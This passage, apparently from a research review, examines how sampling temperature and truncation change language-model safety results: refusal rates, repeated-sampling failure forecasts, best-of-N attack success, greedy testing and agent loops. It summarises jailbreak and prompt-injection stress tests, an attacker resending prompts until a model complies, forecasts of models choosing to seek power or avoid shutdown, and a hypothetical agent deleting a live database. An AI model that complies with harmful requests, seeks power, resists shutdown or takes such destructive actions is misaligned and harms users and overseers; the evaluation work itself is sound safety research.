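Average rates also depend on the judge. Kaya's judge rated 21.1% of one model's answers as harmful, compared with 38.3% under human labeling. Much of the gap came from answers that hit a 128-token limit just as they began to comply. Human labeling treated these as harmful, but the judge tended not to, because they were cut off before the harmful content appeared. Since the choice of judge can change the rate by 17 points, a difference of a point or two between temperatures is hard to interpret.

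### Does nonsense explain the low compliance?

Larsen suggests that compliance may have been lowest at T = 1 because the answers were too incoherent to help anyone, but does not test this. Howard and colleagues came close to testing it. They sampled from seven open models at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2, and ran a detector for garbled text alongside a panel of three judges.

At very high temperatures, a low rate of compliance with harmful requests is not good evidence of safety, because garbled output can account for all of it. With top-p set to 0.9 and no other truncation, 70.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers were garbled at T = 1.5 and 99.97% at T = 2.

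Howard and colleagues then used truncation that kept the text readable, and refusals still became rarer. The table gives the share of 1,000 harmful requests that each model coherently refused:

| Model | Greedy | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 75.6% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.5% | 83.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.3% | 78.7% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 82.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 85.0% | 78.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.9% | 75.7% |
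| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.7% | 71.9% |

Garbled answers do not count as refusals here, so part of each drop in refusals comes from garbled answers rather than compliance. The detector flagged at most 7.2% of any model's answers to any set of requests as garbled. Qwen3.8-27B's refusals fell by 9.6 percentage points, so its readable answers that did not refuse rose by at least 2.4 points.

Howard and colleagues broke down the results for Qwen2.5-7B on harmful requests that it refuses under greedy decoding. When the temperature rose from T = 1 to T = 2, readable answers that did not refuse increased from 4.3% to 6.2% of samples, and garbled or unclassifiable ones increased from 0.1% to 1.2%. The higher temperature therefore weakened refusals, and incoherent answers were too rare to hide much of the effect.

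Almost no output was garbled at T = 1, which is evidence against Larsen's explanation but doesn't rule it out, since Larsen sampled from the whole vocabulary and Howard and colleagues did not. The same low rate could also occur if the model switched from complying with some requests to refusing them, and there is some evidence of such switches even at T = 2. On a different set of harmful requests, Gemma-4-E2B refused 83.5% under greedy decoding and 85.1% at T = 2.

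The paper's headline result doesn't include these gains. At T = 2, the models kept an average of 91.9% of the refusals they gave under greedy decoding. This figure tracks only those original refusals, so it can't exceed 100%. It also counts refusals of harmless requests, which an operator might want to reduce.

Higher temperature also changes the wording of refusals. The share of Qwen2.5-7B samples that opened with a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry, but I can't," fell from 72.5% at T = 1 to 47.3% at T = 2, mostly because the model declined in other words. A test that detects refusals by their stock phrases would wrongly show a large drop in safety.

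To preserve refusals at high temperatures, Howard and colleagues start each answer with greedy decoding. If it opens like a refusal, their system finishes it greedily and returns it. Otherwise, the system discards those tokens, usually the first two or three, and samples a new answer at the high temperature. At T = 2, this preserved 98.3% of greedy refusals and slowed other answers by only 2 to 4%. The method does not help when the greedy answer is itself harmful.

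### Larger models and medical systems

These safety experiments used small open models and single requests. Howard and colleagues' largest model, with 27 billion parameters, lost the most refusals in the table, while the 12-billion-parameter Gemma lost the fewest, so larger size had no obvious protective effect. The models' truncation settings differed somewhat, which makes this comparison rough. We can mostly only infer how the strongest commercial models would behave, and users can no longer set the temperature on several of them.

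*The Injection Paradox* (2026) is one of the few comparisons that include more recent commercial models, though it measures brand recommendations, which are milder than harm. It counted how often GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a particular brand, including when someone had planted promotional text in the documents the models were given. Between T = 0.3 and T = 1, the rates differed by at most 8 percentage points, and for Sonnet 4.6 by at most 4. With 50 to 100 trials per condition, differences this small could easily be chance. The paper reports averages, which don't show whether individual recommendations became less consistent.

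Medical studies measure errors that could harm patients, though these are mostly mistakes and not broken rules. Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026), in *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, had six commercial models from 2024 question a simulated patient and choose a diagnosis. When the patient insisted on a wrong explanation, accuracy fell by 7 to 39 percentage points. Lowering the temperature from 1 toward 0 did not reliably prevent the drop, although in ordinary consultations it improved GPT-4o's accuracy by 3.2 points and Gemini 1.5 Pro's by 4.7.

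This is roughly what we would expect from the refusal example if the patient has made the wrong diagnosis the most probable one. Having a separate reasoning model make the final diagnosis from the transcript worked much better, raising accuracy by about 10 to 39 points for most of the models.

Temperature mattered more in a system that checks photographs of meals for hazards to people with trouble swallowing. *Multimodal LLM-driven IoT digital healthcare platform for intelligent dysphagia dietary monitoring* reports that one model missed 9.2% of hazards at T = 0.01 and more at T = 0.7. In *ConfTriage* (2026), which classifies lung nodules as benign or malignant, temperature mattered less than the wording of the prompt. Across five prompts and five temperatures from 0 to 1, the system's score for telling the two apart stayed between about 0.884 and 0.916, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

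In multi-step work, too, a higher temperature can make a model much less consistent with little change in its average performance. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran their medical-records agents at T = 0.05 and T = 0.7. With Llama-3.1-8B, the share of runs that passed the benchmark fell only from 22% to 18% at the higher temperature. But among tasks in which the agent placed any order, the share of pairs of runs whose orders differed rose from 33% to 78%. With Qwen3-4B, the pass rate went from 31% to 30% and the disagreement from 8% to 29%.

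Flip rates also depend on the system around the model. *ALLMTS* (2026) compares ways for a model to judge how urgently a patient needs care. One version looked things up on the web, and its answer changed across ten runs in 13 of 50 scenarios. Another followed a written medical guideline step by step and was right on all ten runs in 47 scenarios.

### How many samples a safety test needs

If decisions flip, one answer per request is a poor guide to what the model usually does. Larsen worked out how poor for Llama 3.1 8B, by comparing the most common label in one or three answers with the most common label in all five:

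| Answers per request | T = 0 | T = 0.3 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

A tester needs one answer at T = 0, three at 0.3, and all five at 0.7 or 1 to agree with the full set of five more than 97% of the time. When Larsen pooled the temperatures and compared against all 20 answers, reaching the same level of agreement took ten answers. These numbers are probably too low, because the smaller samples come from the same set they are compared with, and five answers per temperature is a small set.

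Errors on single requests only partly cancel out in a benchmark's total. Fraser and colleagues ran all 440 instructions five times on the same model at T = 0.7, and the results varied enough that a lucky or unlucky run could change a researcher's conclusions.

The number of samples also affects the flip rate itself. If a model complies with a request with probability q, the chance of seeing both decisions in n independent samples is

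1 − (1 − q)^n − q^n

For q = 0.05, this is 23% with five samples and 64% with twenty, even though the model is equally unstable in both tests. Larsen's 23.6% and Prasad and Pal's 53.0% can't be compared directly unless both tests took the same number of samples per request. Bellibatlu and colleagues report the share of pairs that disagree because it avoids this problem. Its expected value is 2q(1 − q), or 9.5% in this example, however many samples the tester takes.

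None of these sample sizes is meant for finding rare harm. If a model complies with a request 1% of the time, all five samples will be refusals in 95% of tests. In those tests, the most common label will be correct, but the tester won't see that the model ever complies.

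## How common are rare harmful outputs, and does cutting off unlikely tokens remove them?

A model that complies with a harmful request 1% of the time will usually pass a test of five samples, and may then answer the same request for thousands of people. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one harmful answer grows with the number of answers just as the chance of a failure grows with the number of steps in a long run:

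| Harmful answers | 1 answer | 100 answers | 10,000 answers | 1,000,000 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A test of 100 answers has a 1% chance of including a harmful output that occurs once in 10,000 answers. If users request a million answers, they will get about 100 harmful ones. Attackers can exploit this by repeating a request until the model complies.

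Prompts differ in how often they produce harmful outputs, though. An average rate of 0.1% could mean that every prompt produces harm one time in a thousand, or that one prompt in a thousand produces it every time. Sending many prompts once each estimates the average equally well in both cases, but can't tell them apart. Researchers have to send the same prompt many times to find out which case they have.

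### Sending the same prompt a hundred times

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies an idea from electronics, where engineers raise the heat or voltage to make rare faults appear sooner. The method (APST) sends the same prompts repeatedly at several sampling temperatures (T) and counts the failures. Broadwater tested GPT-4o and three open models on 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories in a public safety benchmark. A short test, meant to resemble ordinary benchmarking, drew three answers per prompt at T = 0. The long test drew 100 answers per prompt at T = 0, 50 at T = 0.5 and 20 at T = 0.8.

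Two of the open models, Gemma 3N E4B and GPT-OSS-20B, looked almost equally safe on the short test, scoring 0.978 and 0.989 out of 1. On the long test at T = 0, Gemma failed in 19.5% of its answers and GPT-OSS in 7.8%.

Most of those failures weren't harmful content. The judge counted an evasive reply to a harmful request as a failure unless the reply explicitly refused, and such replies make up 14.1 of Gemma's 19.5 percentage points. Gibberish makes up 6.1 of GPT-OSS's 7.8 points. Counting only harmful content, the rates fall to 5,361 per 100,000 for Gemma and 1,262 for GPT-OSS. Gemma's rate is still about four times as high, a difference the short test didn't show.

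The extra samples probably did not expose the difference. An average over three answers per prompt is noisier than an average over 100, but its expected value is the same. The short test gave evasive replies half a point. Under that scoring, Gemma's labels from the long test average about 0.88, compared with 0.978 in the short test. The short test had 270 answers, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and something else probably differed between the two tests. More samples do raise the share of prompts that fail at least once, and that share was higher in the long test for all four models.

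A companion paper, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026), shows that failures are unevenly spread. In a short test at T = 0, 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three answers, while several prompts failed all three times, so much of the measured failure was systematic. The paper found that failure-rate estimates for most prompts settled after 20 to 50 answers. That is enough to tell a prompt that fails 20% of the time from one that fails 2% of the time, but a prompt that fails 1% of the time still has about a 61% chance of showing no failures in 50 answers.

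The two papers also differ on temperature. The companion paper reports that failures became more common as temperature rose. In the main paper, the failure rate changed little between T = 0 and T = 0.8 for three of the models and fell from about 8% to about 3% for GPT-OSS. The main paper's comparison is better evidence because it matched prompts and numbers of answers. Most of GPT-OSS's improvement must have come from producing less gibberish, because its other failures totaled less than 2% at T = 0.

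### Forecasting the worst prompts

A developer may test a thousand prompts before releasing a model that will receive billions, and the worst prompt among those billions is likely to be much worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict how much worse in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They start from a prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled answer to it shows a particular behavior. This is more informative than a simple pass, because a prompt that has never produced harm in testing can still have an elicitation probability of one in a million.

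The forecast concerns the largest of these probabilities. Let Q(n) be the level that only one prompt in n reaches, so that Q(1,000) is roughly the elicitation probability of the worst prompt in a thousand. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
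3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected after release.

The straight line means that −log Q(n) follows a power law, shrinking in proportion to a fixed power of n. In an invented example, the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴, so a tenfold increase in prompts halves the exponent. If the pattern continues, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a probability of 10⁻², or 1%, and the worst in 100,000 will have 10%. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would almost certainly have seen no harmful output.

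Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, is the reason to expect such a line. The largest values from many different distributions follow one of three general shapes, and one of these, the Gumbel, gives a straight line here.

To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances, and measured how likely several Claude models were to give harmful information in reply. They then used a small set of queries to forecast how likely the worst query in a large set was to draw out harmful information. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, including test sets of only 100 queries, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low, which is the worse error for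 safety, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments measured the probability of one exact harmful sentence, because a program can compute that without generating any answers. This shortcut misses every other wording of the same content. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for key terms. Their forecasts for the worst query were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on the shortcut.

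They also found that the overall chance of harm can be high even when the risk from each query is low. If users send 500,000 different queries and each has a one in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99%. This is the clearest case of harm that sampling creates, because if the safe answer is the most probable one for every query, greedy decoding would give a safe answer every time.

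Developers who use greedy decoding still need to forecast rare harmful outputs. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues gave models two-option questions in which one option was, for example, to seek power or avoid being shut down. A greedy decoder picks that option whenever its probability exceeds 50%. The researchers varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model, and forecast what share of system prompts would raise the probability above 50% when none in the test set had. The forecasts were off by a factor of about 11 on average, which is large but far smaller than the simpler method's factor of more than 10,000.

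All of this assumes that people will send the same kinds of queries after release as in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study users who change their queries in response to the model's answers. The line is also fitted to ten data points, so a few unusual prompts can change its slope.

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the prompts fixed and forecasts what happens as the number of tries grows. "Best-of-N" here means that an attacker makes N attempts and needs only one to succeed, whereas in ordinary best-of-n a judge keeps the best answer. The paper's method, SABER, uses the results of 100 tries to predict what share of harmful requests will have succeeded at least once after 1,000.

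The obvious approach takes each request's observed success rate as its true rate. It goes wrong for requests with no successes in 100 tries, because it assumes they will never succeed, although some may have a true rate of 1 in 500. SABER instead assumes that the true rates across requests follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Under that assumption, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded shrinks by a power law:

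share left after N tries ≈ share left after n tries × (n/N)^α

Fitting the curve to the data gives the exponent α, which is small when many requests have success rates near zero. Suppose α is 0.3 and 40% of requests have not succeeded after 100 tries. Ten times as many tries would halve that share, so about 20% would still not have succeeded after 1,000. If all the requests had the same success rate, the share would fall exponentially and be close to zero by then.

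Feng and colleagues tested this on 159 harmful requests, with two target models, three kinds of attack and two judges. SABER's predictions missed the true share by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for the obvious approach. In one case the true share was 92.6%, SABER predicted 89.4%, and the obvious approach predicted 77.2%. The attacks also changed the wording of the request between tries, so these results describe the risk from a persistent attacker and don't isolate the effect of the decoder's randomness.

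### Does greedy testing hide the risk?

Many safety tests use greedy decoding and one answer per prompt. Joshi and colleagues argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that such tests create an "illusion of robustness." A greedy test records zero risk for a prompt whose most probable answer is safe, even if 10% of sampled answers would be harmful. Their safety experiment compares the share of attack prompts that succeed under greedy decoding with the share that succeed at least once in eight samples. Four of their seven models are enough to show the pattern:

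| Model | Greedy | At least one of 8 samples | Share of the 8-sample risk that greedy misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60% | 75% | 20% |
| Mistral-7B | 30% | 55% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6% | 32% | 81% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 3% | 28% | 89% |

Joshi and colleagues conclude that the illusion grows as models become more capable. But the last column rises steeply mainly because the greedy rate falls. The gap between the two rates is 25 to 27 points for each of the five safest models. The caption to these results also attributes the pattern to "our simulations," so it isn't clear to what extent the numbers were measured from real answers.

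A larger problem is that the comparison switches from greedy decoding to sampling and from one try to eight at the same time. Eight tries give more chances for harm whenever answers vary, so the table can't show whether a single sampled answer is more dangerous than a greedy one.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, when they re-examined the 2023 experiment by Huang and colleagues. That experiment drew 392 samples per request, spread over 49 decoding settings, and counted the request as a success if a scoring model could pick out a harmful answer among them. It compared the resulting 89% success rate with 31% for a rival attack that got one answer per request.

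Chouldechova and colleagues gave the same 100 harmful requests to two Llama 2 chat models and drew 49 answers to each request at each of the 49 settings, which varied temperature, top-k and top-p. The chance that a single answer was harmful stayed near 20%, except at the highest temperatures. The chance that at least one of the 49 answers was harmful rose with temperature, top-k and top-p.

As with the flip rates at different temperatures, the average didn't show how the spread of harm across requests changed. At higher temperatures, many requests became less likely to succeed, but others went from almost no chance of success to a small one, which makes at least one success much more likely over 49 tries.

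So a greedy test misses nothing if the operator also decodes greedily in deployment, on the same inputs and with arithmetic that gives the same results. Joshi and colleagues are right that the test is misleading when the operator then samples in deployment, which is common.

Greedy deployment has a different weakness because a failure repeats for everyone who sends the same input. Suppose 1,000 people each send the same 1,000 prompts to two systems. In one system, 10 of the prompts always produce a harmful output, while in the other, every prompt produces one 1% of the time.

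| | 10 prompts always fail | Every prompt fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers in a million | 10,000 | about 10,000 |
| Failures found by testing each prompt once | 10 | about 10 |
| Harmful answers left after blocking the prompts that failed the test | 0 | about 9,900 |

The total harm is the same. The deterministic system is much easier to repair, because one test per prompt finds every failure. Until someone repairs it, though, all 1,000 people who send a bad prompt get a harmful answer, and resending the prompt gives them the same one. An attacker who finds such a prompt can also share it, knowing that it will work. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that determinism makes a discovered exploit reliably reproducible.

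Repeated mistakes matter more when each one makes the others worse. If a company runs 500 copies of an agent and all of them read the same misleading invoice, all 500 can send payments to the wrong account under greedy decoding. With sampling, if the wrong account has a probability of 60%, about 300 copies pay it, and somebody may notice that the copies disagree. If the wrong account has a probability of 1%, about five copies pay it with sampling and none do with greedy decoding.

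The easy repair also depends on users sending exactly the prompts that were tested. A small change in wording can change the most probable answer, so a greedy system can fail on untested prompts that closely resemble ones it passed. Agents face such changes constantly because their input includes dates, file contents and error messages. An operator learns more about a greedy agent's behavior by testing many varied inputs than by repeating one input many times.

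### What truncation removes

Truncation is a compromise between greedy decoding and sampling from the whole vocabulary. It removes the least likely tokens but keeps some variety. Whether it removes the harmful tokens depends on how probable they are.

Suppose the next token has four candidates with probabilities of 0.80, 0.14, 0.03 and 0.03, and the third begins a harmful action. With top-p at 0.90, the decoder keeps only the first two, which add up to 0.94, so the harmful token can't occur. With top-p at 0.95, the decoder needs a third token to reach the threshold. If it ranks the harmful token first of the two tied at 0.03, it keeps that token, and rescaling raises the token's probability from 3% to 3.1%.

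Now suppose that the probabilities are 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the second token is harmful. With top-p at 0.90, the decoder needs the top two, which add up to 0.95. It drops the third token, which was harmless, and divides the others by 0.95. The harmful token's probability rises to 15.8%. Top-k and min-p give similar results:

| Setting | Harmful token starts at 3% | Harmful token starts at 15% |
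|---|---|---|
| Top-p 0.95 | 3.1% | 15.8% |
| Top-p 0.90 | 0% | 15.8% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0% | 15.8% |
| Min-p 0.1 | 0% | 15.8% |
| Min-p 0.05 | 0% | 15% |

The increase from rescaling is small, since top-p at 0.90 can raise a surviving token's probability by at most a ninth.

Truncation does more damage when the unlikely token is the safe one. If a conversation has left a model with a 0.92 probability of complying and a 0.08 probability of refusing, top-p at 0.90 removes the refusal, and the model complies every time. Similarly, an agent in a bad state may need an improbable token to begin correcting itself, and truncation can make that correction impossible.

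Even if no single unlikely token ever led to harm, harmful texts could remain, because an unlikely text doesn't have to contain any unlikely token. For example, an agent asked to free some disk space could delete a live database through four ordinary-looking choices: it mistakes a folder with little activity for an unused one, deletes the folder instead of archiving it, picks a command that covers everything inside, and skips the backup. If each choice is a single token with a probability of 0.30, against 0.70 for a safer alternative, the agent makes all four in 0.30⁴ of runs, or about one in 123.

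Top-p at 0.90, min-p at 0.1 and top-k with k = 2 all keep both options at every choice, so none of them changes the rate of deletion. Top-p would have to be 0.70 or lower to prevent the deletion, which at these four choices is the same as greedy decoding. A filter that checks the planned command as a whole, rather than each token separately, could catch the deletion.

Truncation weakens the argument that a violation is bound to happen in a long enough run, because it gives most tokens a probability of exactly zero. But a harmful text becomes impossible only if every way of writing it includes at least one removed token, and the deletion above can be produced without one. Truncation probably helps most with the rarest harms, such as those with a one-in-a-billion chance, because a text that improbable is more likely to depend on a very unlikely token.

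### Measured effects of truncation on safety

There is little direct evidence on how top-p and top-k affect safety, and even less on min-p. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) is one of the few papers to vary top-p and top-k and report the effect on harm. It tested two reasoning models of 7 and 8 billion parameters after training them to decide whether a request is safe before they start reasoning. Attacks generally succeeded more often at higher temperature, top-p and top-k. Temperature had the largest effect, and on one set of attacks the success rate rose sharply once temperature passed 0.8. Top-p and top-k had milder effects, though these were still visible at very high values.

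This seems to conflict with the flat rate that Chouldechova and colleagues found for single answers, but the difference may come from how often the models gave harmful answers to begin with. Their Llama 2 models did so about 20% of the time, so as the decoder admitted more tokens, answers to some requests could become safer and offset those that became more dangerous. A model fresh from safety training presumably refuses most requests by a wide margin, so the main effect of randomness is to make it comply occasionally. If so, stricter truncation helps a well-trained model on requests its training covered, but does little on average for a model that often complies.

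Neither experiment varied min-p, and both counted harmful replies to single requests. We can still only infer from examples like the deleted database whether truncation changes how often an agent takes a harmful action over hundreds of steps.

Most safety studies can't answer this question because they don't vary the sampling settings. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), for instance, ran each open model with the settings its developer recommends. One version of Qwen3-Next-80B ran at a temperature of 0.7, top-p of 0.8 and top-k of 20, while Seed-OSS-36B ran at a temperature of 1.1 and top-p of 0.95. This is a sensible way to measure how models behave in normal use. But if one model is safer than another, part of the difference could come from the sampling settings, and we can't tell how much from these results.

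## Does randomness help a model get out of a bad state?

In the two-state model, the case for randomness depends on how much it raises b, the chance per step of leaving a bad state. The best evidence that temperature raises b comes from loops, in which a model repeats itself without making progress. The evidence on harmful states is more limited, and most of it suggests temperature doesn't raise b.

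### Loops at low temperature

Repetition is one form of the text degeneration that Holtzman and colleagues found in GPT-2. It became less severe as models and training data improved, then returned with reasoning models. *Circular Reasoning* (2026) traces the new loops back to the earlier problem, but notes that a reasoning model may repeat an argument in different words, so filters that look for repeated phrases miss it.

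Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, gave nine open reasoning models the problems from two years of the AIME contest. They drew 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. An answer counted as looping if the same 30-gram, a string of 30 consecutive words or tokens, appeared in it at least 20 times. These are the shares of answers that looped at T = 0 for six of the models:

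| Model | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping became rarer in every model as the temperature rose, and it had largely disappeared at the higher settings.

Developers trained the OpenThinker models, the students, to imitate the answers of QwQ-32B, the teacher. A student that had learned its teacher's probabilities exactly would loop no more often than the teacher, so the gap between 30% and 4% suggests errors in what the student learned. Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its answers to the hardest problems and 13% of its answers to the easiest. Two Phi-4 models instead looped more on easy problems, often because they found the answer and then kept repeating that they were about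 to present it.

### How a loop starts

Pipis and colleagues trained small models on artificial mazes to see how errors in learning turn into loops. Each maze has a start, a junction and five paths, one of which leads to the goal. In the training examples, a walker at any point moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability 0.3. Going back is easy to learn because the prompt always includes the start, but picking the right path at the junction is hard.

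The paper gives a short proof of the general case. Suppose that each step in the training data is an easy, repetitive one with probability p and a useful one with probability 1 − p. Which step is useful depends on the situation, and the model can't tell n such situations apart. The probabilities that best fit the data are then p for the repetitive step and (1 − p)/n for each of the n useful ones.

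With p = 0.3 and n = 5, each path gets 0.14. The model will probably do something other than go back, since the five paths add up to 0.7, but going back is still the most probable single option. Greedy decoding therefore goes back every time. The softmax formula gives the probabilities at other temperatures:

| Temperature | Go back | Take the right path | Take a wrong path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% | 0% |
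| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 42% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 56% |
| 2 | 23% | 15% | 62% |

A higher temperature breaks the loop, but it gives the model no information about which path is right. The right path's probability can't rise above one in six at any temperature, whereas it is 0.7 in the training data.

The trained models behaved much like this. On the hard mazes, greedy decoding reached the goal 5.5% of the time and sampling about 20% of the time, the rate expected from guessing among five paths. When the training examples also included wrong turns and returns, a model at T = 1 reached the goal in 72% of mazes, but its walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner.

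The second mechanism can occur without a hard choice. In another set of mazes, the walker picks among the five paths at random and returns to the start after each dead end. A perfect learner would give every path a probability of 0.2. The trained model's probabilities were slightly off, and its errors recurred. On 80% of return visits to the junction, the model ranked the same path first as on the previous visit. Greedy decoding turns these small errors into a loop. The model went down its most-visited path about 12 times on average, and it reached the goal in 44% of mazes.

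Here accuracy was about 99% at every temperature above zero, and at T = 1 the walks were as short as a perfect learner's.

OpenThinker3-1.5B did something similar in one contest answer. It made a mistake about a sum of digits, reached a contradiction, started again, and repeated the mistake several times.

Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap because of this difference between the two kinds of maze. A little randomness nearly fixes the problem when the learned probabilities are almost right, but when they are badly wrong, it turns an endless loop into a long search that often fails. The contest answers fit this description, since the student models still wrote much longer answers than their teacher at temperatures where the students rarely looped.

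### Loops become harder to leave

After a model has repeated itself several times, the repeated text in its context makes another repetition more likely. In two of OpenThinker3-1.5B's looping answers, the probability of the top token rose toward 1 after the final loop began. *LoopGuard* (2026) likewise describes repetition as a self-reinforcing state in which the model concentrates its probability on very few tokens.

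Pipis and colleagues produced this effect in the second kind of maze by making 1% of the training examples endless loops. The probability of the most-visited path then rose from an average of 0.21 on the first visit to 0.80 on the tenth. At T = 1, the chance of choosing a different path therefore fell from 79% to 20%. At T = 0.5, the chance on the tenth visit would be under 2% if the other four paths shared the remaining probability equally. Randomness is thus likely to help most in the first few rounds of a loop, and a low temperature removes much of that benefit.

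The paper's appendix comes close to measuring how temperature changes b. The researchers took two looping answers, cut them off at three points where the model was stuck, and had both student and teacher continue from there 50 times at each of two temperatures. GPT-5 judged whether each continuation made real progress:

| Where the model was stuck | Student, T = 0.7 | Student, T = 1 | Teacher, T = 0.7 | Teacher, T = 1 |
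|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restating a fact about the problem | 1 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 32 of 50 |
| Returning to the same contradiction | 19 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Rechecking the same sums | 10 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 34 of 50 | 42 of 50 |

Raising the student's temperature from 0.7 to 1 clearly helped with the sums and probably helped with the restated fact, but it made almost no difference to the contradiction, where the student was reasoning from a false equation. Under greedy decoding, the student never left the first and third loops in five attempts, but it eventually noticed the contradiction by itself and later got stuck again. In every row, handing the text to the better model helped more than raising the temperature.

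These are three points in two answers by one small model, so the exact ratios mean little. The pattern still makes sense, because a higher temperature can interrupt a repeated phrase at any token but may add little to the probability of the particular new thought needed to correct a false belief.

### The argument for random policies

An older theoretical case for randomness comes from the study of agents that can't fully observe their surroundings. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, proposed that such agents should consider random policies as well as deterministic ones. A policy here is a rule for choosing actions based only on what the agent currently observes.

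An agent starts at one end of a row of three rooms. The exit is in the middle room, and the two end rooms look identical. If the agent's rule is "go right", it gets out from the left room but walks into a wall forever in the right one. If the rule is "go left", it gets stuck in the left room instead. An agent that flips a coin at each step to choose a direction always gets out eventually, after two steps on average.

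*Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (2024) credits Singh and colleagues with the general result that when an agent's information leaves out something relevant, the best random policy does at least as well as the best deterministic one. In the paper's small example, the best policy takes one of two actions about 39% of the time.

Randomness stops helping once the agent can tell where it is. *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs* (2021) proves that wherever an observation could have come from only one state, a deterministic choice can do at least as well as a random one. Memory can also replace randomness. An agent in the three rooms that remembers hitting a wall can turn around, so it gets out in 1.5 steps on average, faster than an agent that flips a coin. In an example from *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable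 Markov Decision Processes* (2018), the best deterministic policy without memory reaches its target two-thirds of the time. Adding randomness improves on that but can't guarantee success, while a deterministic policy with memory succeeds every time.

A language model has memory, because its earlier words and actions stay in its context. Each round of a loop lengthens that context, so the model never receives exactly the same input twice. A deterministic model could therefore follow a rule such as "don't repeat a command that has just failed". The theory gives little reason to add randomness to a model that uses its history well.

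In practice, models often use their history badly. The maze models had every earlier visit to the junction in context and still looped. In *DeLoop*, Chen, Singh and colleagues (2026) found the same in agents. They gave Qwen3-8B tasks that require many calls to software tools, and counted a run as looping if the agent repeated an identical call and got an identical result. With its full history in context, the agent looped in 29.0% of runs.

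Many agents see only a summary of their older steps, because the full record would not fit in the context or would cost too much. Different situations can then look alike, as the end rooms do. In Chen and colleagues' tests, summarizing raised the share of looping runs to 57.3%. They also found that the agent repeated its latest call in 3.3% of samples when the history included that call and its result, and in 48.8% when only that record was left out.

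For the agents with summaries, the share of runs that looped rose from 57.3% at temperature 0 to 63.3% at temperature 0.7, whereas it should have fallen if the theory carried over directly. The share of tasks completed also rose, from 25.1% to 29.3%. With 300 tasks, either change could be chance.

The measure also doesn't show whether an agent recovers from a loop, because it counts an agent that repeats one call and moves on the same as one that stays stuck until the end. The runs at T = 0.7 were longer, at 17 steps instead of 15, which left more room for a repeat. The results are consistent with higher temperature making the agent both enter and leave loops more often, but they don't establish it.

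Training reduced loops far more than any decoding setting did. Chen and colleagues searched the agent's own runs for repeated calls, paired each one with the first later action that was different and non-repeating, and trained the model to favor that action over the repeated call. The share of runs that looped fell to 6.1%, and the average run shortened from 15 steps to about 5. The agent completed 25.9% of tasks, barely more than before, so this model's loops wasted steps more than they caused failures. With the larger Qwen3-32B, the same training raised completed tasks from 37.7% to 44.8%.

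### Random words do not guarantee varied actions

The coin in the three rooms chooses between actions, whereas temperature changes the choice of tokens, and many different strings of tokens can lead to the same action. Suppose an agent's command has failed and the agent has an 80% chance of retrying it, spread across twenty wordings. Its runs will read differently, but four out of five will repeat the command.

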